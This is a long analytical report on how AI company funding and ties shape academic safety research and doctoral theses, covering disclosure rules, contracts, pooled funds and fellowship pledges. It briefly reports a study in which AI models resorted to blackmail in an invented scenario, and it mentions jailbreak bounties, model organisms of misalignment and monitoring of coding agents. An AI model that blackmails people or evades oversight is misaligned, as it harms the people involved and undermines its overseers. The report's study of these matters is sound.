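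On the other hand, the search missed many ties. The researchers could also check CVs for journal editors, and the public sources they used for authors showed only 14% of the years in which an editor had company funding. The true share of articles with ties is therefore probably above 49%, though perhaps not by much, because many of the missing years may belong to people whose other ties the search had already found.

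About a third of the articles with an academic editor had an editor with a recent company tie, and none of those articles disclosed it. After adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that only one article in five had no authors, reviewers or editors with company ties. That figure depends on the anonymous reviewers being similar to the 82 who agreed to be named.

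Ties were much less common among individual researchers. Only 21% of the authors had one, but an article has a tie if any of its authors does. Even if ties were spread at random, an article with three authors would have a 51% chance (1 − 0.79³) of including someone with a tie. Ties were actually concentrated, with 10% of the authors accounting for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. A few well-connected professors can therefore affect many articles, and presumably many students.

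The researchers also grouped the articles by the references they shared. In the groups on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis, about half of the articles had company ties, as we would expect if ties were unrelated to topic. Ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation and less common in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm caused by the platforms.

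Bak-Coleman and colleagues had warned about this pattern, but the data don't show that companies caused it. Companies may have chosen researchers who already worked on misinformation, or their money may have led others to take it up. The search could also have exaggerated the difference. It relied partly on public grant announcements, so it would find more ties in a subject that companies fund through open competitions than in one they fund quietly.

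A tie in a particular paper is even weaker evidence of bias. If sponsorship made favourable conclusions a third more likely, as the medical evidence suggests, about three-quarters of the favourable sponsored studies would have been favourable anyway, and readers can't identify those studies from a list of funders. Disclosure does give readers a reason to check a study's methods more carefully.

### What the counts reveal about students

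*The Elephant in the Room* gives the most direct evidence on students. Abdalla and colleagues picked one author at random from each paper at a leading language-processing conference in 2022 and searched for their CVs, which gave a sample of 681 people. More than a third were students. Of the students with enough information online, 74% had held a company scholarship or done a company internship. The share was 81% in the United States, 75% in China and 65% in Europe.

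Among professors, 38% in Europe and 72% in America had received company funding, but the gap between the regions was far smaller among students. Younger European researchers may be forming closer ties with companies. Another possible explanation is that internships, which count in the students' figure but not the professors', are common in both regions.

The 74% comes from a single conference, and students with prestigious internships may be more likely to post a CV. When a second person rechecked 20 of the authors, the two checkers agreed on whether someone had done an internship only 71% of the time. They disagreed mostly because one of them had failed to find the information. The figure also doesn't separate a three-month internship from a scholarship that paid for several years of a doctorate, so we can't use it to estimate how many students were on industrial doctorates. The conference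 took place before Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety fellowships existed.

A study that compares industrial doctoral students with ordinary ones can understate the effect of company ties, because many of the ordinary students will have ties too. Suppose 10% of students without a tie have dropped an idea that a company might dislike, and a tie of any kind doubles this to 20%. All the industrial students have ties, so 20% of them would have dropped an idea. If 74% of the ordinary students also have ties, their figure would be 0.74 × 20% + 0.26 × 10%, or 17.4%. The study would find a difference of 2.6 percentage points, even though a tie raises the rate by 10 points.

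An internship probably affects a student less than three years on a company's payroll would, so the real comparison should be less distorted than this. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by asking ordinary students about their company ties and separately analysing the students who have none. In language processing, though, only a quarter of the students might have no ties, and they may have avoided companies because they already distrusted them.

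## Which safety questions companies and universities study

If working for a company changes what researchers study, companies' safety papers should cover different subjects from universities' papers. Two counts of papers give some idea of whether they do. They cover company staff and academics in general, not doctoral students. One count ends in July 2024 and the other in March 2025, so both are already out of date in such a fast-moving field.

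### A count of 1,178 safety papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). Most were in OpenAlex, an open research database, but OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so the researchers added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

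To find the safety papers, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "testing" and "trust", which roughly halved the collection. A language model then judged whether each remaining paper was about safety or reliability, leaving 1,178. The researchers' broad definition includes any technical or policy research that identifies or reduces harm from AI, or makes models more reliable, before or after release.

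OpenAI's o3-mini model then read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of eight categories.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Benchmarks and audits of what models can do and how they fail |
| Alignment | Making models behave as people intend, including work on deception and power-seeking |
| Risks after release | Products' effects on users and society, such as addiction, persuasion and misuse for profit |
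| Ethics and bias | Unfair treatment of particular groups |
| Agents | The safety of AI agents, alone or together |
| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models reach their outputs |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and disclosure |
| Privacy and security | Attacks on models, leaks of personal data and theft of weights |

Strauss and colleagues used fractional counting but assigned each author only one affiliation, giving priority to the eleven institutions in the study. A doctoral student who listed both Inria and Meta would therefore count entirely toward Meta.

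After this adjustment, the universities had 438 safety papers, about 12% of their papers on generative AI, and the companies had 255, about 17% of theirs. The companies therefore weren't neglecting safety as a whole, but their work was concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release. They left research on bias largely to the universities and published little on policy, AI agents or risks after release.

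The companies' choices probably influenced the field more than these numbers reflect. Their generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. A single paper can change such totals considerably, though. The data exclude about 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, almost three-quarters as many as all of OpenAI's other papers had combined.

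Allowing only one category per paper also affects the results. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, were classified as alignment rather than risks after release. Similarly, if a company team trained a model to treat men and women equally, the sorting model might have classified its paper as alignment, but would probably have classified a sociologist's paper on the same problem as bias. Some of the apparent division of labour may therefore come from how each side describes its work.

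The universities, like the companies, tested models mostly in laboratory conditions. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to roughly estimate that only 15 to 35% of the papers on testing dealt substantively with problems after release. The proportions were about the same for companies and universities.

### How small the gap after release is

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for keywords about high-stakes uses and harms after release. They found 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%), and concluded that companies "severely neglect" these risks. The table breaks the figures down by subject, as shares of all 1,527 company papers and all 3,578 university papers.

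| Subject of keywords | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
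| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

The overall gap is less than two percentage points. If the companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 of these papers in just over five years instead of 67. Company incentives might explain the 26 missing papers, but they can't directly explain why universities, which don't sell AI models, devoted 94% of their papers to other subjects.

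The pattern in the table also fits poorly with an explanation based on incentives. Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap between companies and universities. Both gave almost the same small share to persuasion, sycophancy and addiction, subjects on which a company might have a lot to hide. Companies gave twice the universities' share to factual and coding errors. The numbers are so low that a few papers could change most of these comparisons, but they don't suggest that companies consistently avoided the most embarrassing subjects.

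A keyword search is also a crude way to find research on harm. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones were among the safety papers. The search would count a paper on using a language model to summarise hospital records, but might miss one on a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to self-harm if it contained none of the chosen words. Companies also report some of what they learn about released products in other ways, and Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks.

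Strauss and colleagues could reply that many academics also have company ties, so the same incentives might be lowering the university figure. But their data don't show which academics had such ties.

### What three companies published up to 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked more closely at fewer papers, 80 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. It included only papers about developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. This excluded work on problems with systems already in use, so the study couldn't have found most of the research that Strauss and colleagues thought was missing.

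A paper qualified if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation or if the company published it on its website. If the first author was a university student working with a company mentor, the paper would count only if the company put it on its site. Delaney and colleagues read the titles and abstracts, chose the best category for each paper and used a language model to check their choices. Nine of their eleven categories contained at least one paper.

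| Approach | Papers | Change they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Likely to remain common |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Likely to remain common |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Likely to remain common |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Likely to remain common |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Some increase |
| Honesty | 3 | Some increase |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some increase |
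| Safety by design | 2 | Little |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Some increase |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little |

Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered whether research on each approach would help each company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They left out the values of the companies' staff and leaders because it was unclear how these would affect the choice of topic.

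Research on human feedback makes chatbots less likely to offend people, less likely to produce text that the law may prohibit, and much more helpful.

Companies have little incentive to study model organisms, which are models deliberately made misaligned for research. News of such a model might alarm the public and encourage new regulation. If one of a company's products later caused harm, a court might also be more likely to find the company negligent, because its own research had shown the danger. Model organisms are usually simpler than the best available models, so researchers learn little from them about building better products.

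Multi-agent safety studies the risks that arise when several AI systems interact, such as pricing programs colluding to keep prices high. If systems from three companies cause an accident together, it is hard to say who is responsible, so no single company has a strong reason to prevent it. Delaney and colleagues thought, however, that companies would need agents that cooperate well. They also warned that their count of zero was too low, because their search missed relevant work published by Google DeepMind.

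Researchers working on safety by design look for alternatives to current training methods, such as building systems that come with a mathematical proof that the risk is below a set limit. A company would have to wait years for any benefit, and might then have to replace methods that already work well.

Delaney and colleagues expected these three approaches to progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities.

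### What has changed since 2024

Model organisms have become much more popular than Delaney and colleagues expected. They thought the approach would remain unattractive to AI companies in general, although they foresaw that Anthropic, which pioneered it, might continue with it against its apparent interests. Anthropic lists model organisms as a theme of its fellowship, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists them among the subjects that mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer through the MATS training programme.

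The analysis may have underestimated how useful an alarming result can be to a company that warns the public about AI and wants to recruit people who share its concerns. The term has also become broader, so part of the apparent growth may come from relabeling. Anthropic, for example, uses it for the fellows' blackmail study, which tested ordinary models in an invented setting rather than models with a deliberate flaw.

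They were right about control. No company paper was mainly about it by July 2024, but mentors from all three companies now offer it as a subject. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI also uses a model to review the actions and reasoning of its internal coding agents and alert the company to possible violations of its rules.

The other two gaps, multi-agent safety and safety by design, seem to have lasted longer. The institute lists neither as a mentoring subject for any of the three companies. However, a companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus* (2026), a research agenda, makes multi-agent stability one of its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Google DeepMind's fund for outside researchers includes "robust safety guarantees", which is close to safety by design, and Delaney and colleagues noted that the British government had already committed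 £59 million to a programme on AI with such guarantees. A student interested in either subject may find it easier to get support from a university or a public funder than from a company mentor.

A mentoring list shows what a company wants to support, but not how much research it produces. The institute counted 34 safety papers relevant to extreme risks from the three companies in 2024, 38 in 2025 and 20 in the first five months of 2026. The count isn't divided by topic, so it doesn't show whether the mix has changed. It also leaves out papers on hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact), one of the everyday problems on which companies have published most.

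A company can publish more safety papers even as their share of its research falls. The institute counted 7 safety papers from Anthropic in 2023 and 20 in 2025, but *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, found that the proportion of Anthropic's research posts about safety clearly fell, while OpenAI's rose. This evidence is weak because a language model classified the posts from their titles alone and a short post counted as much as a long paper. The analysis also notes that Anthropic's product teams may simply have started to publish more. Anthropic's fellowship has added other fields, which fits that pattern.

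### Why companies and universities choose different subjects

Strauss and colleagues attribute much of the difference to commercial interest. If they are right, we would expect companies to study what improves their products and avoid what might lead to a lawsuit. Company research does often follow products. In papers on language processing, Abdalla and colleagues found that Alphabet, which owns Google Translate, concentrated heavily on translation, and that Salesforce, whose business is customer communication, concentrated on dialogue systems. The large number of papers on human feedback and the companies' interest in factual errors, which customers notice, also fit this explanation. The growth of research on model organisms fits it less well.

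A better test would compare companies with different businesses. A company that earns its money from advertising has more to lose from research on addictive chatbots than one that mainly sells software to other firms, so it should publish less on the subject. The count includes only six company papers on persuasion, sycophancy and addiction, which is too few for this comparison.

Access to data is another possible cause, but it can't be the only one. Companies publish slightly less than universities about harms after release, even though they have the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues therefore combine the two explanations, arguing that companies have little reason to publish what they find and that academics, who do have a reason, lack the data. This fits the figures, though an explanation with a separate cause for each low number is hard to disprove. It does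 predict that university research on real-world harms will increase when usage data become available. Public collections of chatbot conversations already exist, so researchers could check whether such papers became more common after each collection was released.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers increasingly withhold training code, parameter counts and dataset sizes. We expect this to reduce university research on how the leading models are trained, even if academics are as interested in it as ever.

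Companies and universities may also each be doing what they are best at. Universities have medical schools and social scientists, which could explain their larger shares of papers on medicine and misinformation even if no company avoids those subjects. Interpretability is harder to explain this way. Delaney and colleagues think it suits universities well because it doesn't require the largest models and produces publishable results. But it was the companies' second most common subject, and most of those papers came from Anthropic.

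Research on search engines suggests how joint projects might combine these strengths. *Understanding Teams and Productivity in Information Retrieval Research (2000-2018)* (2024) found that academics covered a wide range of subjects, while company researchers usually concentrated on particular platforms and commercial applications. Joint papers combined work on algorithms with experiments using specific tools or datasets. Later joint papers increasingly covered human-centred subjects such as bullying on social media, which isn't an obvious choice for a company that wants to protect a product.

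Researchers' own beliefs about risk may matter as much as their employer's interests. Someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe has good reason to work on alignment at either a company or a university. Strauss and colleagues, who criticise this outlook, say it spread through company research and then reached universities, including centres at Berkeley and Stanford. The outlook could explain why both companies and universities published so little on harms after release, and why Anthropic worked on model organisms when its commercial incentives seemed to discourage it.

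Comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company would also help. If they kept studying the same subject, their own beliefs would probably matter more than their employer. But companies may hire people who already work on the subjects the company wants studied, so the comparison would also need researchers who moved for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job.

These explanations lead to different predictions about industrial doctorates. If commercial interest matters most, students with a company supervisor should do less research on harms after release than other students. If access to data is the main obstacle, they should do more, because they can use the company's records. If companies and universities just have different strengths, more theses should apply university methods to company data. If beliefs matter most, students should mostly keep the interests they had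 before the doctorate.

### How to compare doctoral theses

Nobody seems to have compared the topics of jointly supervised AI theses with those of other AI theses. Compagnucci and Spigarelli called for studies of how industrial doctorates affect students' research in the long term, but official evaluations have mostly measured economic results. For example, *The impact of CIFRE theses on corporate R&D*, a French project by IPP, examines graduates' salaries and companies' patent applications and value added.

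Plantec and colleagues (2020) distinguish collaborative projects that respond to a company's needs from those that begin with a research question. They cite a study of two European universities in which scientists performed better scientifically when they did not take on projects in response to companies' calls. This finding concerns the quality of the research rather than its subject, and both kinds of project involve a company.

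The nearest precedent is from the building industry. *Effects of construction industry support for PhD projects* (Bröchner and Sezer, 2020) surveyed 125 Swedish graduates, partly to compare the research topics of students employed by companies with those of students employed by universities. Because an industry fund had supported all the graduates, and construction firms had submitted the applications, the comparison can help show whether the employer affects the choice of topic, but not whether industry funding does.

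France would be a good place to do this for AI because it has a scheme for industrial doctorates, called CIFRE, and an unusually good register of theses. *Doctoral Theses in France (1985-2025)* (Aboucaya and Jasim, 2026) presents a corrected version of the register, with titles, supervisors, examiners and identifiers that link to the full text of many theses. The original register also contains abstracts. Neither version appears to mark which students had CIFRE contracts, but CASD's *CIFRE* describes ministry records of these contracts from 2003 to 2018, which researchers can use with the ministry's permission. They would also need newer records, since students who started in 2018 would mostly have finished before the recent growth in safety research.

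The researchers could match each industrial thesis in computer science with an ordinary thesis from about the same year by a student of the same professor. This would prevent differences between professors from looking like the effect of a company. The Danish study of graduates' incomes used similar matching.

Two people would then read each title and abstract, with company names removed, and classify the thesis without knowing which kind of doctorate it came from. They should be able to choose more than one topic, to avoid the problem with sycophancy papers. They would also record whether the thesis was about models before or after release, and whether its findings could embarrass a company that sold such models.

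The main difficulty would be finding enough theses. Suppose that 6% of ordinary theses and 4% of industrial ones were about harms after release, as in the papers that Strauss and colleagues counted. The study would need about 1,860 theses of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. ANRT made almost exactly that many CIFRE awards in 2024 across all fields. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, about 435 of each would be enough, and several years of computer science theses might provide them. A French study could therefore detect a large effect of company supervision on thesis topics, but would probably miss a small one.

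Even a clear difference between the subjects of industrial and ordinary theses might arise because students who prefer commercial subjects choose industrial doctorates. The French register includes theses still in preparation once universities have reported them, so researchers could save the titles of this year's new theses and compare them with the final ones. If the two groups had similar subjects at registration but different ones at the end, the likely cause would be something that happened during the doctorate. If they differed from the start, the cause could be the student's preferences, the professor's or the company's, and researchers would need interviews to find out which.

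Repeating the study in other countries would be harder. Aboucaya and Jasim found that Germany has no open register that researchers can download in bulk, and that its records don't include examiners. Spain's register names supervisors and examiners, but has no reliable way to distinguish people with the same name. Sweden collects theses from several universities in one database, and WASP has both industrial and university-based students, so researchers could compare the two groups fairly within one programme. But few of its industrial students had finished by 2025, so for now researchers would learn more by interviewing them than by counting their topics.

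## Rules and funding arrangements that limit a sponsor's influence

Measuring how companies affect thesis topics could take years, but universities, conferences and funders can limit a sponsor's influence in the meantime. Their options range from a short statement at the end of a paper to a fellowship that replaces the company's money. Each option works against only some kinds of influence, and hardly anyone has tested how well.

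### Telling readers who paid

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, requires the final version of every accepted paper to include a funding statement and a list of competing interests. Both cover the 36 months before submission. Funding means any outside support for the paper itself, including stipends, hardware, cloud computing and help with programming. Competing interests are other financial ties that readers might think influenced the paper, such as a part-time company job.

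An industrial doctoral student who published under a university address would therefore have to name the company, and a lab fellow would have to declare the stipend and computing budget. Authors must also list money "promised to be paid", so they might have to declare a signed job offer, but not the hope of a job.

Authors don't have to say whether the sponsor reviewed the manuscript or could block its publication. A student could follow the rule exactly without readers learning that the company had removed an experiment. Asking about these powers would add perhaps two lines to the statement.

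*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) sets out the disclosure rules of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Authors, reviewers and editors must disclose relevant ties confidentially when a paper is submitted. Organisers can then keep people with a conflict of interest from judging the paper, but readers don't see the disclosures. NeurIPS has almost the opposite system. Authors add a funding statement after acceptance, so readers see it but reviewers don't. The ACL's confidential form only partly achieves what Bosten and Kleinberg wanted, which was a simple statement or checkbox that would make conflicts of interest transparent.

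NeurIPS also expects authors to list their jobs, including part-time consulting, in a public profile on the reviewing website OpenReview, and it can reject a paper without review if a profile is out of date. Prospective doctoral students can use these profiles to check a professor's company ties before joining the lab, which may help them more than a statement on a paper published three years later.

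Medical researchers have more experience with the effects of disclosure. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funder. The 269 doctors who replied were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had paid for the trial. But they trusted rigorous company trials less as well as weak ones, so disclosure made them more sceptical without helping them tell good research from bad. In a 2019 experiment at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues found that reviewers gave papers similar scores whether or not they saw the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures.

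The Cochrane review showed that disclosure hasn't removed sponsorship bias from medicine either, though the bias might have been worse without disclosure. If AI papers named their sponsors as consistently as drug trials do, researchers could measure sponsorship bias in tests of AI models too.

All of this depends on authors declaring their ties in full, which many social media researchers have failed to do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people on Meta's list of research awards and fellowships, but only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged Meta's funding. The comparison is loose because one person may write ten relevant papers and another none. The group suggests asking authors about their ties several times during publication, keeping a database that journals share, and retracting papers whose authors fail to disclose. The first two measures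 would help people who forget, but retraction would be harsh on a student who had misunderstood the form.

### What a contract can guarantee

Unlike disclosure, a contract can take away some of a sponsor's powers. Removing the company's veto over publication would stop it from suppressing a paper, but the company might then refuse to give the student access to an unreleased model. A reasonable compromise would let the company remove specified secrets, such as model weights or customers' data, but not the paper's findings. Someone at the university with no ties to the company could settle disputes about what counts as a secret.

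A fixed limit on delay is easier for a company to accept, and Aalborg University's model agreement already sets one of three months. The ACL has a more suitable rule for research that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards. Authors who find a new attack must try to contact the developer at least 30 days before publishing it anywhere, and must document the attempt. The 30 days can overlap with peer review, so the rule may not delay the paper, and a developer that doesn't reply can't block publication.

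The ACL's rule doesn't apply when a model behaves badly without an attack, so a student who found that a chatbot flattered people in ordinary conversations could publish immediately. A contract could make the same distinction and also set a maximum delay, since the ACL's 30 days is only a minimum.

The partners could also remove the need to wait for patents. Patel and colleagues found that some professors with company jobs kept all their joint work in the public domain, while others gave the company a non-exclusive licence. Keeping the work in the public domain suits safety research well, but a company that hopes to sell the result would give up its advantage over competitors.

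Contract terms on publication won't help a student whose professor also works for the sponsor. Such a student needs a supervisor who takes no money from the company, like the additional adviser that the University of Washington provides. Meeting the student for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, would take 135 hours over a three-year doctorate. Finding a supervisor may be harder than finding the time, because so many computer science professors have company ties. A statistician or psychologist might be able to do the job, since part of it is noticing when the student's interests and the company's differ. Patel and colleagues also recommend that professors who take long leave to work at a company agree with their university on plans for mentoring students and managing conflicts of interest.

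Students also need to know that they can finish if the company withdraws. Denmark's innovation fund requires private companies to name someone who could take over the project, but a replacement may be hard to find for research on one company's model. Companies could instead pay into a shared fund for students whose sponsor withdraws. Suppose that 100 French students are on the minimum salary of €27,600 and five lose their sponsor with a year left. Paying those five for the year would cost €138,000 before employers' contributions, or €1,380 per student across all 100. Students could still lose access to the company's model, so they should also have a version of the project that works on an open-weight model.

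Bak-Coleman and colleagues advise academics to ask whether a company will see the results first and can then decide whether to continue. A doctoral contract could forbid the company to withdraw because of a finding and require it to report any changes it makes to a model during a study. While academics were working with Meta on the 2020 American election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not disclose when they published. An AI company could similarly strengthen a model's safeguards halfway through a student's tests, so that the student would be measuring two different systems.

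Nobody seems to have tested whether terms like these lead to more findings that are unfavourable to the sponsor. A university that adopted them for all new contracts could compare the resulting theses and papers with those from earlier years. It would also need to count the companies that refused to sign, because the terms can't protect anyone if no company accepts them.

### Funds that several companies pay for

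When several donors share the cost of a fund, no single company has to approve a project. Two such funds support AI safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs the AI Safety Fund, and the UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project. The terms in the table come from the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* and the Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

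| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Total | More than $10 million | £27 million |
| AI companies that contribute | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other donors | Schmidt Sciences, two other foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn | Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, Schmidt Sciences and others |
| Latest awards | 11 grants, worth over $5 million | 60 grants, usually £50,000 to £1 million each |
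| Applications | More than 100 | More than 800 |

The AI Safety Fund was more independent of its donors when it began. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed it until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum then took over. The fund approached the researchers who received its first grants, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. For the second round, it invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The Forum describes the review as rigorous but doesn't name the reviewers in its announcement. It will spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent problems. Under this arrangement, no single company chooses a student's project, but the Forum, an organisation of AI companies, still decides which subjects are eligible.

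The Alignment Project has a more detailed procedure. Staff at the institute judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. They chose 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. A separate panel, which excluded the staff who had helped write the full applications, then assessed them, and a board made the final decisions. By contrast, a lab fellow's mentor may both advise the fellow and influence a hiring decision.

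The institute's guidance allows each donor to take part in the selection by scoring applications against its own criteria. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more projects that have already passed review. This is plausible for the first round, since OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed many of the proposals. Anthropic backed the fund from the start, and it is unclear whether it scored any applications. The fund's UK AI Security Institute advisers, who guide its research focus, include Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

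Grants from pooled funds give some reason for optimism. Delaney and colleagues had expected AI companies to neglect multi-agent safety and safety by design. Two of the AI Safety Fund's 11 new grants are for work on multi-agent systems, one of them at the University of Toronto. The Alignment Project is supporting LawZero, a non-profit developing a system meant to be safe by design. Companies may be more willing to share the cost of such work than to do it themselves. OpenAI says it wants outsiders to explore ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. But pooling money can't help with a subject that all the company donors would rather avoid, unless the public bodies and foundations insist on it.

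Neither fund is designed to support a whole doctorate. The UK AI Security Institute says in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that grants can pay doctoral students for work on a project but are not intended to cover a four-year PhD. A student can't lead an application without an employment contract at the host institution. If the lead applicant moves to another university, the grant agreement ends, which could leave a student without funding. Recipients own their discoveries, but the institute decides any restrictions on publication case by case, so even with this funder a student should ask about them before starting.

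Shared funds can also stop. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, said a second round was due to open after the first. The UK AI Security Institute has since closed applications, and it says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

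### Protecting people who test models from outside

Students with independent funding may still need a company's permission to test its models. The terms of use for most commercial models forbid attempts to get around their safeguards. The company can close the account of anyone who tries, and could also threaten to sue.

The social media company X, formerly Twitter, told some academics to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. They also say that Facebook sued New York University's Ad Observatory, which collected political advertisements from volunteers, but the article they cite describes a threat rather than a lawsuit. A threat may be enough to stop a doctoral student who can't afford a lawyer or spare a year.

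In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test AI models in good faith. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed rules on responsible disclosure, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a student whose account is suspended halfway through a study may be unable to finish it. In 2025, many of the same researchers also proposed standardizing flaw reports and sharing them with other developers whose models might have the same problem.

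Companies have adopted parts of this. Anthropic, for example, offered outsiders up to $15,000 in 2024 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous subjects. Under such a bounty, researchers have permission to attack a model, but the company decides who may take part and which faults qualify, so a study of whether a chatbot encourages delusions might not. It is unclear whether any major developer has made both promises for good-faith safety research in general.

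A safe harbour would help students at universities most. An industrial doctoral student would still owe the employer confidentiality, and a fellow would still depend on the sponsor's goodwill. But both could use it to test rival companies' models, and a former fellow could use it to re-examine the sponsor's. Attackers might pretend to be researchers, but requiring people to register and report what they find would reduce that risk to companies, if someone other than the company decided who could register.

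### The Future of Life Institute's pledge

The Future of Life Institute goes further than the other funders by trying to influence where its doctoral fellows work afterwards. It wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". Fellows must confirm they know its view that joining certain AI companies, even on a safety team, does more harm than good. The view applies to companies racing to build AI at or beyond human level without pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

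Fellows who take a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship agree to donate half of their gross pay, including bonuses and shares, to a charity that they and the institute both accept. The wording gives no end date for the donations.

Suppose a former fellow earns $300,000, pays tax at a flat 30% and donates $150,000 under the pledge. The fellow keeps $105,000 after paying $45,000 in tax if the donation is fully deductible, or $60,000 if none of it is. Either way, the pledge greatly reduces the financial reward for pleasing a future employer during the doctorate.

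The pledge doesn't affect other rewards that might draw a fellow to a company, such as its models, its colleagues or the chance to make the models safer. It also doesn't seem to cover an internship during the doctorate, and a fellow could avoid it by waiting slightly more than two years.

The main objection to the pledge is that safety teams may do valuable work that outsiders can't do. For instance, Anthropic's staff used the blackmail findings to change how the company trained Claude. If such work reduces the danger, the pledge discourages well-trained people from doing it. The institute would reply that these people also help a company compete and make it look responsible. This disagreement is about whether AI companies do more harm than good, which a rule on conflicts of interest can't settle.

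The pledge also makes a student's finances depend on the institute's political judgement, since the institute has to decide whether a company is pushing hard enough for regulation. People who already want to work at a leading AI company have good reason not to apply, so even if former fellows rarely joined one, we couldn't tell how much the pledge had changed their plans.

The institute also influences research topics by defining eligible work mainly as research on existential risks, such as human extinction. Research on preventing self-driving car crashes or racial bias in predictions of reoffending doesn't automatically qualify unless it is part of a plan to reduce such risks. The institute calls this work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. A company might be more willing to fund a student concerned about chatbots' effects on teenagers.

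Within those limits, fellows have been free to criticise what companies do. Three of them worked on a 2023 paper about the fundamental limitations of training models with human feedback, the subject on which AI companies published the most safety papers in Delaney and colleagues' count. One of the three later studied how to break models' safeguards. The sample is small, but independent funding is meant to make this kind of work easier.

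The programme is much smaller than Anthropic's fellowship, with only 17 technical doctoral fellows listed in the classes of 2022 to 2026, eight of them in the first year. The institute will not accept applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme's direction, and it has given no date for a return, so students who hoped to avoid depending on a company now have one fewer alternative. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, the pause also covers its postdoctoral fellowships and its doctoral fellowships on AI governance in the United States and China. The institute doesn't mention the pledge as a reason for the pause.

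### Choosing rules for a doctorate or a fellowship

During a three-year doctorate, a company may change its priorities, lose a mentor or regret the project. The most useful protections are therefore a guarantee that the student can finish and a supervisor the company doesn't pay. A publication delay of up to three months is tolerable, because the student can work on the next paper while waiting. Pooled funding suits a doctorate less well. The Alignment Project recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, so a three-year doctorate would need at least two consecutive grants, and the student would have to start without knowing whether they would get the second.

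For a four-month fellowship, a three-month delay would be far too long. The ACL's 30 days would be more suitable, preferably with a promise in the call for applicants that the company can't veto the result. The fellow also needs someone outside the company to consult. Constellation, which supports Anthropic's safety fellows, has a conflict of interest too because it works for Anthropic. A university researcher who agreed to advise several fellows for a few hours each would be more independent.

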